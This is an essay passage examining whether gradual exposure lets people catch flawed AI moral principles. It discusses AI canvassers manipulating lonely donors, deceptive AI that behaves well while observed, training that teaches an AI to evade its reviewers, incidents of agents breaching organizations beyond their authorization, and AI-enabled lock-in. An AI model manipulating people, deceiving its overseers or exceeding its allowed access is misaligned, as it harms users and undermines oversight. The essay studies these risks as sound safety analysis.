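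Carlsmith compares this to image recognition. A cat detector works well enough on ordinary new photographs, even though researchers can construct pictures that fool it and would never fool a person. Recognizing an unfamiliar cat also takes a less exact idea of "cat" than producing the most catlike image possible. Carlsmith thinks moral constraints are mostly like recognition. An honest person rules out dishonest actions and chooses among the rest for other reasons, rather than looking for the most honest action.

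If the principle in the opening example were only a filter, the −50 option would still pass it, but its extra half point would no longer attract the AI. The AI could still choose that option if it had other reasons to. For example, deception can be profitable for an AI that has to raise money without lying, so a deceptive message that the filter misses is likely to be among the most profitable ones left. Carlsmith acknowledges that a powerful pursuit of some outcome will tend to find ways around whatever constrains it. A reader of his essay doubted that current training would instill the constraints deeply, and expected them to form an outer shell around an AI that mainly wants results.

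Carlsmith's argument also depends on which inputs the AI meets, and those depend on the options open to it. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent AI to be constantly in situations radically unlike its training, simply because it has more options. Carlsmith thinks this is plausible but avoidable. Developers could increase an AI's abilities only in settings where it has no chance to go rogue, test it at the new level, and keep training it on samples of its real work. This would deliberately make its exposure to new situations gradual, but developers would need the patience to do it. Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on smarter-than-human AIs with alien motives to refuse power.

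Carlsmith's standard is also lower than the one moral principles must meet. An AI can cause a moral disaster without going rogue, by doing what it was told under a principle that no longer works. Building the cheerful servant that sacrifices itself, for example, would require no disobedience. Defenders of gradual exposure can still use his point to set aside counterexamples that no AI will ever meet, but not those a step or two ahead.

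### What language models do as cases grow more extreme

Today's language models don't simply maximize a score, so we need experiments to find out whether their moral judgements change smoothly. Few researchers have tested this directly. In the closest study, *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026), Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans put nine leading models in charge of three simulated jobs. In one, the model detects a chemical leak and must decide whether to intervene despite instructions to wait for legal review. They raised the stakes in five stages, from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. They wrote each stage in five wordings and ran every version 100 times.

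No model behaved coherently across all three jobs, and doing well in one did not predict doing well in another. Rewording a case without changing any morally relevant fact shifted how often a model took an action by up to 99 percentage points. This makes it hard to say what a small step is, because a model may treat two cases very differently even when they look identical to a person. Libert and colleagues also checked whether verdicts moved in one direction as the stakes rose, but their measure penalizes only back-and-forth changes, so it can't distinguish a gradual shift from a single sudden flip.

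In *Adversarial Moral Stress Testing of Large Language Models*, Jamshidi, Khomh and colleagues (2026) increased the pressure on models over several rounds of conversation, using deadlines, emotional distress and conflicts of interest. The models' ethical robustness fell sharply past a threshold instead of declining steadily. But the cases themselves did not become more extreme, and the study tested older models such as GPT-4o and scored responses with automated checks for toxic language, unsafe advice and missing refusals.

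Other studies have found large reactions to small details. *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports that some models completely reversed their verdict on a ban when the researchers added that it caused "sleepless nights and anxiety", while people shifted only moderately. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen (2026) collected 129,156 judgements of everyday disputes from four models. Superficial rewording flipped 7.5% of verdicts, about as often as verdicts change when the text stays the same. Telling the same story from another person's point of view flipped 24.3%. These results are less alarming than a shift of 99 points, perhaps because the disputes were everyday ones and the models only had to give an opinion.

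None of these experiments added options one at a time, as a test of the opening example would. *Think Before You Lie* (2026) tested how models respond as honesty means giving up more. It notes that a third option can fundamentally change which of two options people prefer, but does not test this. So the evidence shows that current models' judgements can change abruptly, but not how often they become abruptly worse when the models can do more.

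### Consent, one option at a time

The AI canvasser from the earlier example has to raise as much money as it can from people who consent. At first, it does best with well-argued phone calls. Then its developer lets it remember previous calls, a modest improvement that customers have asked for. The canvasser can now befriend lonely donors and ring them every week. If this raises 5% more than the ordinary calls, the canvasser moves the whole campaign over to it. Many donors are then paying to keep a friend, but they still consent to each gift, and the charity's accounts show only a 5% improvement.

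Carroll and colleagues' example of Bob contains a similar jump. An AI that plans only one or two exposures ahead gains nothing by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, but one that plans three ahead always does so. Planning one more exposure ahead is a tiny technical advance, yet it takes the AI from respecting what Bob wants to changing it. Limiting how far ahead the AI plans would protect Bob for as long as the limit stayed in place.

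Creating minds designed to consent is an extreme way to satisfy the consent principle, just as using stickers is an extreme way to raise a score that counts smiles. Suppose an AI has to find volunteers for a dangerous experiment. It may search for months and persuade one person in a thousand. Once it can make minds that want to volunteer, they are the easiest source of consent, and every volunteer might be one of them. Using consent as a filter doesn't help much here, because the AI can make minds that pass it. A quantilizer based on human recruiters would never do this, since no human recruiter has ever made a mind to order.

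People can also look for the jump before it happens. The developer could run the canvasser with its new memory in simulated calls and compare its conduct with the old version's. A complete change of method for a 5% gain would stand out. But someone would still have to recognize that a friendly weekly call to a lonely person was a problem.

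## Failures that nobody notices in time

The charity's accounts showed a 5% gain, and the lonely donors enjoyed the AI's friendly calls. Gradual exposure protects people only if somebody notices what is wrong with those calls before AI moves on to newer situations. People may miss the problem because each step is too small to object to, or because their standards shift along with the AI's conduct. They may also be unable to judge the new situation, or the AI may behave well only while someone is watching.

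### Steps too small to object to

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer*, Warren Quinn (1990) imagined a man who agrees to wear a device that passes an electric current through his body. Its dial runs from 0 (off) to 1,000. Each week he may leave the dial alone or advance it by one setting and receive $10,000, but he can never turn it back. He can't feel the difference between one setting and the next, but at 1,000 he would be in so much pain that he would return the whole $10 million to have the device turned off.

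Each new setting feels the same as the one before it and pays $10,000, so he seems to have a good reason to advance every week until he reaches 1,000. His preferences are circular, since he prefers each setting to the one below it but prefers 0 to 1,000.

*The Problem of Self-Torture* (White, 2015) quotes Quinn's set-up, in which the man may try any settings he likes at the start of each week before the dial returns to its place. He can therefore discover that 400 hurts much more than 0, but he never reaches a step that he has a clear reason to refuse. A regulator who compares each version of an AI canvasser only with the previous version is in the same position.

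One reply is that the self-torturer should keep better records. *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (Tenenbaum and Raffman, 2012) discusses a proposal by Frank Arntzenius and David McCarthy, in which he tries the settings many times in different orders and describes how each one feels. He might call one setting "moderately painful" 3.7% of the time and the next one 4% of the time. That is evidence of a difference in pain that he can't feel in a single comparison, so he should weigh it against the money, and at some point the money will no longer be enough.

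By the usual statistical standards, she would need about 65,000 trials at each setting to tell 3.7% from 4% reliably. One person can't do that, but a company whose AI holds millions of conversations can. Large samples are probably the best available way to detect small moral changes, but they work only if someone has already decided what to count, and the charity had decided to count donations.

Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the proposal doesn't cover risks. If every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer, a smoker faces the same trade each time and won't find a point in any record where it becomes a bad one. Standard theories of rational choice then seem to allow only smoking forever or never starting, even though smoking a few cigarettes and then quitting seems sensible. AI releases that each carry a small chance of disaster have the same structure.

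Quinn's answer was that the man should decide in advance where to stop, say at 25, and keep to it. The philosopher Michael Bratman added that the man should expect to regret breaking his plan, because he would probably then slide to the end. Tenenbaum and Raffman doubt this, because someone who planned to stop at 25 but stops at 26 has more money and feels no worse, so it is hard to say what she did wrong. White objects that a plan can't explain the mistake of a man who never made one, trusted himself to stop in time and ended up at 1,000. He proposes judging the man by the plans it would have been reasonable to adopt at the start, whether or not he adopted one.

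Tenenbaum and Raffman compare avoiding a life of pain to writing a book. No particular hour of work is necessary, and on any given afternoon, reading one more newspaper article first makes no difference. But a writer who always reads one more article never finishes the book. They conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is. The self-torturer must stop somewhere acceptable, so she may at some point turn down the money even when one more step, taken alone, would be worth it.

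Elson (2016), in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, thinks the puzzle is a version of an ancient one about heaps. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, but repeating this eventually leaves five grains, which are not a heap. So removing one grain must at some point leave something that isn't a heap, even if nobody can say when. Likewise, Elson argues, there is some setting at which one more turn of the dial is not worth $10,000.

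Elson also gives a version with exact numbers. Each turn brings 5 units of benefit, and the total pain at setting *n* is about 1.333 to the power *n*. The tenth turn adds about 4.4 units of pain, so it is worth taking. The eleventh adds about 5.9, which makes it a mistake by less than one unit. This first mistake is thus one of the hardest to notice. Only five turns later, at setting 16, the pain outweighs all the money, and the man would have been better off never starting.

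These philosophers disagree about why the self-torturer should stop, but none of them thinks he can find the stopping point by comparing neighbouring settings. People who expose an AI to new situations gradually should therefore also compare its present conduct with its conduct at the start, and write down a limit before they begin. The charity could compare its donors with similar people whom the canvasser never called, and decide in advance how many donors may come to rely on the calls for company. When the charity reaches that limit, its fundraisers will say that one more improvement would do no noticeable harm, and they may well be right about that improvement.

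*Environmental Damage and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer* (2005) argues that even a group whose members agree on what they want can ruin what they value by following understandable preferences, because environmental damage often accumulates from individually negligible effects. The University of Reading's *Why long term climate choices are hard to make* (2026) gives the example of driving a gas-guzzling car for fun. The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong thinks such a drive normally does no meaningful harm through the atmosphere, and the same reasoning could be applied to every other drive.

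### Standards that move with the change

The self-torturer remembers what it was like to be free of pain. Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe one with amnesia, who forgets every earlier offer, believes that an accident caused his pain, and has no reason to expect another offer. He behaves sensibly each time he takes the money, but he still ends up in agony. He has forgotten how he felt at the start, so he can't use that as a comparison.

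Groups forget in this way when new members replace old ones. Daniel Pauly's *Anecdotes and the shifting baseline syndrome of fisheries* (1995) describes the problem among fisheries scientists. Each generation takes the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses from there, so stocks can shrink enormously over a century while every scientist sees only a moderate decline.

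Andrea Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found the same pattern when they interviewed 108 fishers from three generations for *Rapidly shifting environmental baselines among fishers of the Gulf of California* (2005). The oldest named five times as many depleted species as the youngest. Few of the young fishers realized that large fish had once been common, though they could have asked older people who remembered those years.

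Fishing communities took decades to forget what used to be normal, but a charity could forget within a year or two, because anyone it hires after the weekly calls begin will see them as the ordinary way to raise money. Likewise, users who first use AI as a companion rather than a search tool would see companionship as its ordinary use.

Standards can also move when the same people remain in charge. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied such a case in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on January 28, 1986, killing all seven crew members, because rubber seals in a booster rocket joint had failed. Engineers had first found damage to a seal of this kind after the second shuttle flight, in 1981. The designers had expected none, but the engineers analysed the damage, judged the risk acceptable and let the shuttle fly again.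 When later flights came back with damaged seals, the engineers compared the damage with what earlier flights had survived.

Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. On her account, the engineers mostly followed the rules, and each decision was reasonable given the one before. The night before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters advised against flying in such cold weather. NASA managers challenged the advice, and the company withdrew it.

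The Challenger disaster is uncomfortable for defenders of gradual exposure because NASA had been doing much of what they recommend. It flew step by step and inspected the results, but it wrongly took each safe return as evidence that damaged seals were safe. People who see an AI apply a moral principle to new situations without disaster can make the same mistake and conclude that the principle has been shown to work there.

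NASA also had advantages that moral judges usually lack. Engineers could measure the damage to a seal, and they had a fixed standard to compare it with because the designers had expected no damage. There is no comparable specification for how attached a donor may become to a fundraiser.

But changing standards aren't always a failure. Many people found in vitro fertilization disturbing when the first baby conceived that way was born in 1978. Most people now accept it, and most would say they learned something. Learning and drifting can feel alike to the people whose standards are changing. A dated record of people's first objections and their reasons can't settle which has happened, but it lets someone ask whether anybody ever answered the objections.

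### Situations beyond anyone's judgement

In the cases so far, the judges could have recognized the problem by making the right comparison. Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI safety, has argued that AI could put people in situations where no comparison would help. Machine-learning systems, like the CoinRun player and the cat detector, can fail in situations unlike their training or on inputs designed to fool them. Dai sees no reason to expect human values to lack this weakness, since they too developed in a limited range of situations.

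An AI that sincerely wants to help could then do damage without meaning to. It might give people so much power, or such unfamiliar choices, that their moral development can't keep up and their values give "essentially random answers". While trying to find out what people like most, it could in effect search for whatever fools them. It could also produce wrong but extremely persuasive moral arguments, perhaps because someone asked for help with a moral question. Dai came to suspect that people judge sensibly only in a small, hard-to-define range of situations.

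One reader asked how human values could be mistaken, since they are the standard people use to judge mistakes. A person can be wrong by their own standard if they approve of something when hurried, addicted or misinformed but would reject it after thinking calmly with good information. But they need time and the right conditions to think calmly, and Dai fears AI could take those away.

A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI replied that the comparison with machine learning is weaker than it looks. He agreed that people's quick intuitions would be horribly wrong outside their present environment, but he argued that explicit reasoning is different. People can often tell when a problem is beyond them, and deliberate thought has already worked far from the small foraging bands in which humans evolved, producing calculus and rules for organ donation. Image classifiers, by contrast,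 can fail on pictures almost identical to those they trained on.

Dai accepted that explicit reasoning might reach the right answer given enough time and friendly people to discuss it with. But he thought it was often wrong in the short and medium run, and that perhaps only a small fraction of people were good at it. Intuition and reasoning check each other, and people feel confused when the two disagree. The check fails when both err in the same direction, as they often do when someone wants to believe something. Cults and conspiracy theories show that people can already defeat this check in others, and an AI could try much harder to do so.

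The Berkeley researcher's reply does not fully support gradual exposure. The success of explicit reasoning is evidence that people eventually notice their mistakes, but the argument for gradual exposure depends on their noticing within a few steps, and most of the successes took generations. The reply is strongest where AI's reach grows slowly and people can discuss new cases without involving an AI that has a stake in the outcome.

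Dai also expected manipulating people to be easier than protecting them from manipulation. Someone who wants to change a person's values can easily check whether the attempt worked, so an AI can learn to do it by practice. Training an AI to protect people is much harder, because nobody has a reliable way to tell manipulation from useful information.

The study of AI persuasion by Hackenburg and colleagues shows how this could affect the consent principle. Participants who talked to the AI gave more to charity than those who talked to professional canvassers, and they seemed better informed. They rated the AI as teaching them more, and as more empathetic and more enjoyable to talk to. Most people would use these signs to check whether a fundraiser had treated them well.

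Changes of opinion and a feeling of having learned a lot were poor evidence that the AI's claims were accurate. In the study's experiments on political opinions, the AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and the number of claims predicted how far opinions moved better than the number of accurate claims did. False claims were linked to a feeling of having learned a lot as strongly as true ones were. Among participants who initially opposed a policy, 48% of those who talked to the AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to the different groups of humans.

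Training didn't help the human experts much either. The researchers gave 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that showed how the AI worked, how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and what the AI would have said at any point. Their persuasiveness rose by 1 point, too little to distinguish from chance. The test measured how well they could persuade, and spotting improper persuasion may be easier. But anyone auditing a persuasive AI would also be talking to it or reading its arguments, and Hackenburg and colleagues list influence over auditors among the risks.

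This doesn't prove that the AI wronged anyone. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which bypasses their judgement by deceiving them. Much of what the AI did looks like persuasion by this definition, and some of the models were more accurate than the humans. But the distinction depends on people being able to inspect the reasons, and participants who could barely tell true claims from false ones were poorly placed to do so.

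The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* describes an experiment in which 233 people made financial and emotional decisions with an AI assistant. When the assistant had a hidden motive to push poorer options, people chose unfavourable ones about five to eight times as often, yet still rated it "very helpful". A company that relied on user ratings to detect this harm would have found nothing wrong.

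The danger may be smaller outside the laboratory for now. Simon thinks that turning persuasive ability into meaningful influence is harder than the experiments suggest, and Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, judges that AI probably doesn't yet out-persuade professionals outside the lab. The political conversations in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted a median of 14 minutes, and people who aren't being paid probably wouldn't talk for that long. These are good reasons to think there is still time to revise the consent principle.

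But Linch also says it is surprisingly hard to know how persuasive AI is now, or was even three months ago, and that people understand this ability much less well than its ability in hacking or mathematics. Without a good measure, people may not realize that AI has reached the stage where ordinary consent is no longer enough.

Checking later doesn't solve the problem. When Hackenburg and colleagues offered the donors another chance to give about four and a half months afterwards, neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect. That is reassuring about lasting changes in what people want, but it also means that an inspector who tested donors for signs of influence then would find none, although the charity would already have the money.

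### Good behaviour under observation

Yudkowsky gives a further reason to distrust a good record. Suppose a stranger says he will give you a billion dollars on Wednesday, in a transaction that would let a con man steal ten billion from you instead. Asking him for five-dollar bills on Tuesday shouldn't reassure you, because a con man would hand them over just as an altruist would.

Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that someone is a con man, and that an honest person would always pay you five dollars when asked. If a con man would always pay too, the chance is still 50% after a hundred payments. If a con man would carelessly refuse one request in ten, ten payments in a row lower the chance to about 26%. A test is informative only to the extent that a bad candidate would fail it. A more capable AI would make fewer careless mistakes, so passing the same test would be weaker evidence of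 good principles.

The philosopher John Danaher was troubled by this, because it seems to imply that no amount of evidence could rule out a later betrayal. Yudkowsky accepts the conclusion for evidence from an AI's short-term outward behavior. He thinks other kinds of evidence could help, such as monitoring an AI's thought processes and keeping a permanent record of its first intention to hide them, before it is able to do so. This works only if the monitors can read those thoughts correctly.

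Testing an AI in small steps at low stakes is rather like testing a possible con man by trusting him with five dollars. A defender of gradual exposure can answer that people would raise the stakes gradually too, to fifty dollars and then five thousand. Impatient con men would run off with a smaller sum, and everyone would learn what to look for. Since there are many different AI systems, some deceptive ones would probably expose themselves early. But a con man patient enough to wait for ten billion dollars would pass every earlier test, and those tests would also have removed his less careful competitors.

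Training can teach an AI to fail in ways its reviewers miss, even if it has no plan to deceive them. Suppose the charity's staff review a sample of the canvasser's calls, and its developer trains it to get good reviews. It learns which phrases make reviewers uneasy and stops using them, but keeps befriending lonely donors in more acceptable words. The reviews improve every month while the befriending continues.

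### How long people have taken to notice

Notice time can rarely be measured, but some recent incidents give a rough idea of it. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users excessively, and the company began withdrawing it three days later, as it explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. After the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on July 16, and OpenAI found on July 20 that its own agents were probably responsible, according to the *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

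The other two took longer to come out. Over the summer, OpenAI's agents probed US government sites, including a Medicare portal, and the government did not learn of the Medicare probe for 84 days. Anthropic disclosed on July 30 that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency.

| Incident | Began | What ended the interval | Length |
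|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters users | April 25, 2025 | OpenAI started withdrawing the update, April 28 | 3 days |
| Agents attack Hugging Face | July 11, 2026 | OpenAI traced the attack to its agents, July 20 | 9 days, or 7 from the attack's end |
| Agents probe a Medicare portal | June 18, 2026 | The government learned of it, September 10 | 84 days |
| Anthropic's models breach organizations during tests | April 2026 | Anthropic disclosed the breaches, July 30 | 3 to 4 months |

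The intervals end at different kinds of event. The last two end when outsiders learned of the failure, and the companies may have known earlier. This difference matters less than it seems for gradual exposure, because regulators and the public can't revise a rule in response to a failure they don't know about.

If AI's reach doubled every four months, it would grow by less than 2% during a three-day delay and by about 60% during an 84-day delay. In the earlier example of the timing condition, which had eight months, an 84-day delay would leave just over five months for revision, and a four-month delay would leave four.

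In most of these incidents, agents breached instructions by going where nobody had authorized them to go, and anyone who saw the facts could recognize that without thinking about ethics. The table therefore shows how long people take to notice that something has happened, not how long they take to recognize a moral error. Recognizing a moral error probably takes longer, because people have to judge the facts correctly as well as see them.

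The GPT-4o update comes closest to a moral error, since it told people what they wanted to hear instead of what was good for them. According to OpenAI, some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its measurements looked good and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. OpenAI corrected it quickly because the flattery was crude enough for users to mock it in public. A version that flattered people more skilfully would have drawn fewer complaints and might have scored even better in the tests.

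The table also leaves out failures that nobody has noticed yet, so failures typically take longer to notice than these cases suggest, probably. Hugging Face had security staff who look for intruders, and GPT-4o had hundreds of millions of users, some of whom were bound to object. The lonely donor has only the canvasser's weekly call and looks forward to it, so the donor probably won't object.

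## Actions that cannot be undone

The lonely donor probably won't object to the canvasser's calls, but an inspector might. Suppose the inspector objects within a month, and the charity stops the calls and refunds the money. The donor is sad for a while but otherwise no worse off. People noticed the failure and could repair most of the harm, as the argument for gradual exposure requires. Some failures cause harm that can't be repaired, even if people notice it on the first day.

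### What "irreversible" means

An action is irreversible for a group of people if nothing they could do afterwards with the resources they have would bring back what they valued in the earlier situation. This definition is more useful than the literal one, under which every action is irreversible because nobody can change the past. Whether an action is irreversible therefore depends on who is trying to reverse it, what resources they have and what they care about. Someone who breaks a vase can usually replace it, unless it was the last thing her mother made. Irreversible harm can also be small enough to bear, like the donor's sad month. So the premise that people can undo harm or bear it fails only when the harm is both irreversible and too great to bear.

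Physical loss is the simplest kind of irreversible harm. If an AI follows a bad principle for deciding which patients get treatment, correcting the principle helps only later patients.

Releasing information is another action that cannot be undone. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own computers, as OpenAI did with the flattering version of GPT-4o. But once people have downloaded a model, withdrawing it would require every one of them to delete their copy. If 10,000 people have copies and 99.9% of them delete theirs, ten people still have one and can make more.

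Creating new beings gives people new obligations. If a company builds minds that gladly consent to anything, and people later decide that this was wrong, they can stop building more, but they can't get rid of the existing ones without killing them. Freeing them would do little for them, since they want only to serve, and changing what they want would override the only wishes they have.

Finally, there is lock-in, a state of affairs that, once established, resists change for a very long time. The law may still allow people to change course, but those with the power to do so never will.

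Armstrong gives an example based on total utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's welfare. By this measure, 100 trillion people with a welfare of 0.01 each (1 trillion in total) are better than 10 billion people with a welfare of 80 each (800 billion). Philosophers call this the repugnant conclusion, and Armstrong pictures the larger population living on muzak and potatoes. He fears that people might create this population and only then discover an objection to total utilitarianism.

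Finding the objection after the 100 trillion people exist would not help much. Their lives would be slightly worth living, so hardly any moral theory would allow killing them. They would also outnumber the original population 10,000 to one in any vote on a new principle.

### What waiting is worth

People in Armstrong's example should have spent longer looking for the objection, and economists can calculate how much such a delay is worth. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, asked when to develop wild land if nobody can restore it afterwards and its future value is uncertain. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year. Both concluded that waiting has extra value, which economists now call quasi-option value, because people who haven't yet acted can still use what they learn. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries,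 notes in its guidance that this value requires uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn.

In a simple version with two periods, let *b* be the known benefit of acting in the first period and *B* the uncertain benefit in the second, which may be negative. People who act now get both. People who wait and learn what *B* is will act only if it is positive. On average, the two choices are worth

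act now: *b* + E[*B*]

wait and learn: E[max(*B*, 0)]

where E means the average over all the possibilities. The quasi-option value is how much better it is to wait and learn than to wait and learn nothing, or E[max(*B*, 0)] − max(E[*B*], 0).

Suppose a country must decide whether to let companies build minds that want to serve. Starting now brings a benefit of 5 in the first period (all numbers here are invented). In the second period, there is a 70% chance of a benefit of 20, because the minds are content, and a 30% chance of a loss of 30, because they secretly suffer.

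| Policy | Minds are content (70%) | Minds suffer (30%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build now | 25 | −25 | 10 |
| Wait, learn nothing, then build | 20 | −30 | 5 |
| Wait, learn, then decide | 20 | 0 | 14 |
| Build 1% now, learn, then decide | 20.05 | −0.25 | 13.96 |

Waiting to learn is worth 14, because a country that discovers the suffering never builds the minds. Building now is worth less, though on average it is better than never building (0) or building later without learning more (5). The quasi-option value is the value of waiting to learn minus the value of building later without learning more, or 14 − 5 = 9.

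Waiting to learn is better than acting now whenever *b* is smaller than the average loss that waiting avoids, which here is 30% of 30, or 9. If people think the chance of suffering is only 10%, the average loss avoided is 3, and they will start building at once. So the calculation doesn't protect against a counterexample that nobody suspects, which is another reason to take remote thought experiments seriously.

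Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information would arrive whether or not anyone developed the land. People who believe in gradual exposure usually assume instead that they learn about AI mainly by using it. If they are right, waiting is worth only 5 and building now is worth 10.

A small trial is better than both. In the last row of the table, the country builds 1% of the minds, finds out whether they suffer, and then decides about the rest. This gradual exposure does almost as well as free information. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, likewise found that some standard conclusions change when people can develop part of the land instead of only all or none of it.

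The trial does well only because building 1% of the minds does 1% of the harm and reveals as much as building all of them would. That may be roughly true when the harm is suffering, although the few minds that suffer still have a serious complaint. It isn't true of released information, since letting 1% of users download a model is nearly the same as releasing it to everyone. A trial period also gives little protection against a ruler who can use it to make his power permanent.

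### One chance to be right

Carlsmith thinks the central difficulty in giving AI safe motives is "generalization without room for mistakes". People can't simply test an AI in a situation where it could take control from humanity, because if it did, nobody could try again. They have to train and test it in safe situations and rely on its good conduct carrying over. Even if it does, they face the same problem each time they give the AI new powers or build a stronger one.

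Gradual exposure ought to keep these leaps small. But as AI becomes more capable, people can safely test it in fewer situations. Carlsmith suggests that a superintelligence skilled at manipulation might be dangerous even to talk to. Other situations cannot be staged, such as how an AI would behave after cancer has been cured. Even where tests are safe, testers may misjudge what they see, or recognize bad behaviour and be unable to train it away. AI companies, for example, still struggle to stop users from tricking models into breaking their rules.

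Carlsmith doesn't think any of this makes success impossible. For example, he is confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had one. Similarly, an AI that learned to cheat in training wouldn't necessarily try to take over the world. He also thinks that one successful leap is meaningful evidence that the method works, and that the AI that made it can help people prepare for the next.

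As with the possible con man, though, a bad method might also pass. Suppose people think it equally likely that their method works 99% of the time and that it works 60% of the time. One success raises the chance that they have the good method from 50% to 62%. Five in a row raise it to 92%, but people with the bad method have only an 8% chance of succeeding all five times.

In an earlier essay, *On first critical tries in AI alignment* (2024), Carlsmith observes that having only one chance is often harmless. People drink from a bottle of water, for example, even though they have only one chance to be right that it isn't poisoned. People also landed on the Moon at the first attempt, after practising in similar but less risky conditions. Two months earlier, the crew of Apollo 10 had flown a lander to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and come back. But the engineers could use physics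 to work out which differences between the rehearsal and the landing mattered, and nobody has a comparable theory for moral principles.

*Irretrievability, or Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (Yudkowsky, 2026; ASI is artificial superintelligence) gives examples of space missions that failed despite good preparation. In 1993, NASA lost contact with the $813 million Mars Observer three days before it was due to enter orbit. Fuel and oxidizer vapours had probably leaked past a valve during the 11-month flight and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA could test a probe in a vacuum chamber, but not in 11 months of weightlessness.

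His other probe, Viking 1, fits the argument about revising principles more closely. It had worked on Mars for six years, and its engineers had designed it to receive software updates by radio so that they could fix problems. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so they could not send another to correct the mistake.

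A revised moral principle could make its own mistakes harder to discover. Suppose people amend the consent principle so that an AI decides whether someone's consent was informed, and the same AI handles complaints. If the AI judges consent badly, it will probably reject the complaints that would have exposed the mistake.

Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* is more hopeful about correction. It compares safeguards for early AGI to the bumpers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter, and proposes that even if researchers can't work out how to give AI the right motives, they can catch and fix the wrong ones. This could work as long as the AI can't do anything irreversible before researchers fix it. The repair system also needs as much testing as the system it repairs, as Viking 1 shows.

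Yudkowsky also uses France's defeat in 1940 as an analogy. German troops crossed the border one unit after another, but France had no time to build better defences in between. A reader replied that Germany also had only one chance and won, so the number of chances doesn't determine how hard a problem is. Other readers thought the real disagreement was about how much people can learn from weaker AI, which historical analogies can't measure. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky allows that ordinary human science could solve AI alignment with a hundred years and unlimited retries, so for him the difficulty depends heavily on whether people can try again.

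### Damage that builds up

Long before modern AI, the philosopher Hans Jonas worried about technology that people cannot test safely. In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), he argued that earlier ethics could treat each act as a fresh start, because nature and society were much the same afterwards. Modern technology, he argued, changes the conditions in which people act next, and these changes accumulate, so people facing the latest choice can't rely on experience from before the changes began.

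Jonas argued that evolution and technology both work by trial and error, but evolution makes tiny changes and never risks everything at once, so it can tolerate countless mistakes. Technology moves in large, fast steps, and he thought that people are free to take the first one but soon have no choice about the ones that follow. He concluded that when a technology might endanger the survival of genuinely human life, people should give more weight to predictions of disaster than to predictions of success.

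Smaller steps would address his complaint about size but not his complaint about accumulation. Nobody would have stopped the Mars Observer mission over one day's leak. In the same way, relying on AI advice a little more each year could leave people unable to judge the advice, even if no single year did noticeable harm.

Still, some accumulated damage heals. Governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is slowly recovering. Moral judgement may recover less easily, because the people who would have to restore it are those whose judgement has declined. Giving priority to predictions of disaster, as Jonas does, also doesn't always favour caution, since refusing a technology such as a vaccine can be disastrous too.

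### How lock-in could happen

In Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman define lock-in in terms of predictability. A feature of the world becomes locked in at some moment if there was real uncertainty about its long-run outcome before then, and far fewer outcomes have a serious chance afterwards. This covers human extinction, but also a ruler who could change course and never will.

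Past regimes ended because leaders died and their successors wanted something else, supporters rebelled, foreign powers invaded, or new technologies changed people's values. Finnveden and colleagues argue that AGI could remove all these causes. A dominant regime could store its values as an AI mind, keep copies in many places, and replace its soldiers and officials with loyal AI systems. When it was unsure what to do, it could consult a fresh copy of the original mind, which would have had no chance to drift.

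They claim only that this is feasible, and they are less sure that an AI's values would stay fixed than that a regime could store them or defend itself. They also suggest that a cautious regime could keep its AI out of any situation in which the original values might give unclear answers, and could even halt progress in philosophy. This is especially worrying for anyone who relies on gradual exposure, because people would never see the regime's principles fail and so would have no occasion to revise them.

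MacAskill adds in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025) that a future dictator might not need to spy on anyone, because he could design citizens who endorse him. Lock-in could also happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances partly because older scientists die and new ones take their place. If moral progress works this way, people who could choose the next generation's values might end that progress by passing on their own.

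MacAskill also describes how a government could reach lock-in by stages, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". It secures its power for 10 years, uses that time to secure the next 20, then uses those to secure the next 40, and so on. If it has a 10% chance of losing power in each stage, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten stages, which would last 10,230 years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves at every stage, the government has about an 81% chance of never losing power. The decisive stage may be the first ten years, when the government still looks like an ordinary one that people could remove.

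MacAskill is not confident that such events will happen, and he grants that a dictator might later give up power. Others are more doubtful. The economist Robin Hanson argued in Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* that only one power taking over everywhere could make values permanent, and that even this power would meet alien competitors in about a billion years. The Cold Takes blog post *Weak point in "most important century"* concedes that its author's case for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy". Finnveden and colleagues also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that, without ageing, the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer.

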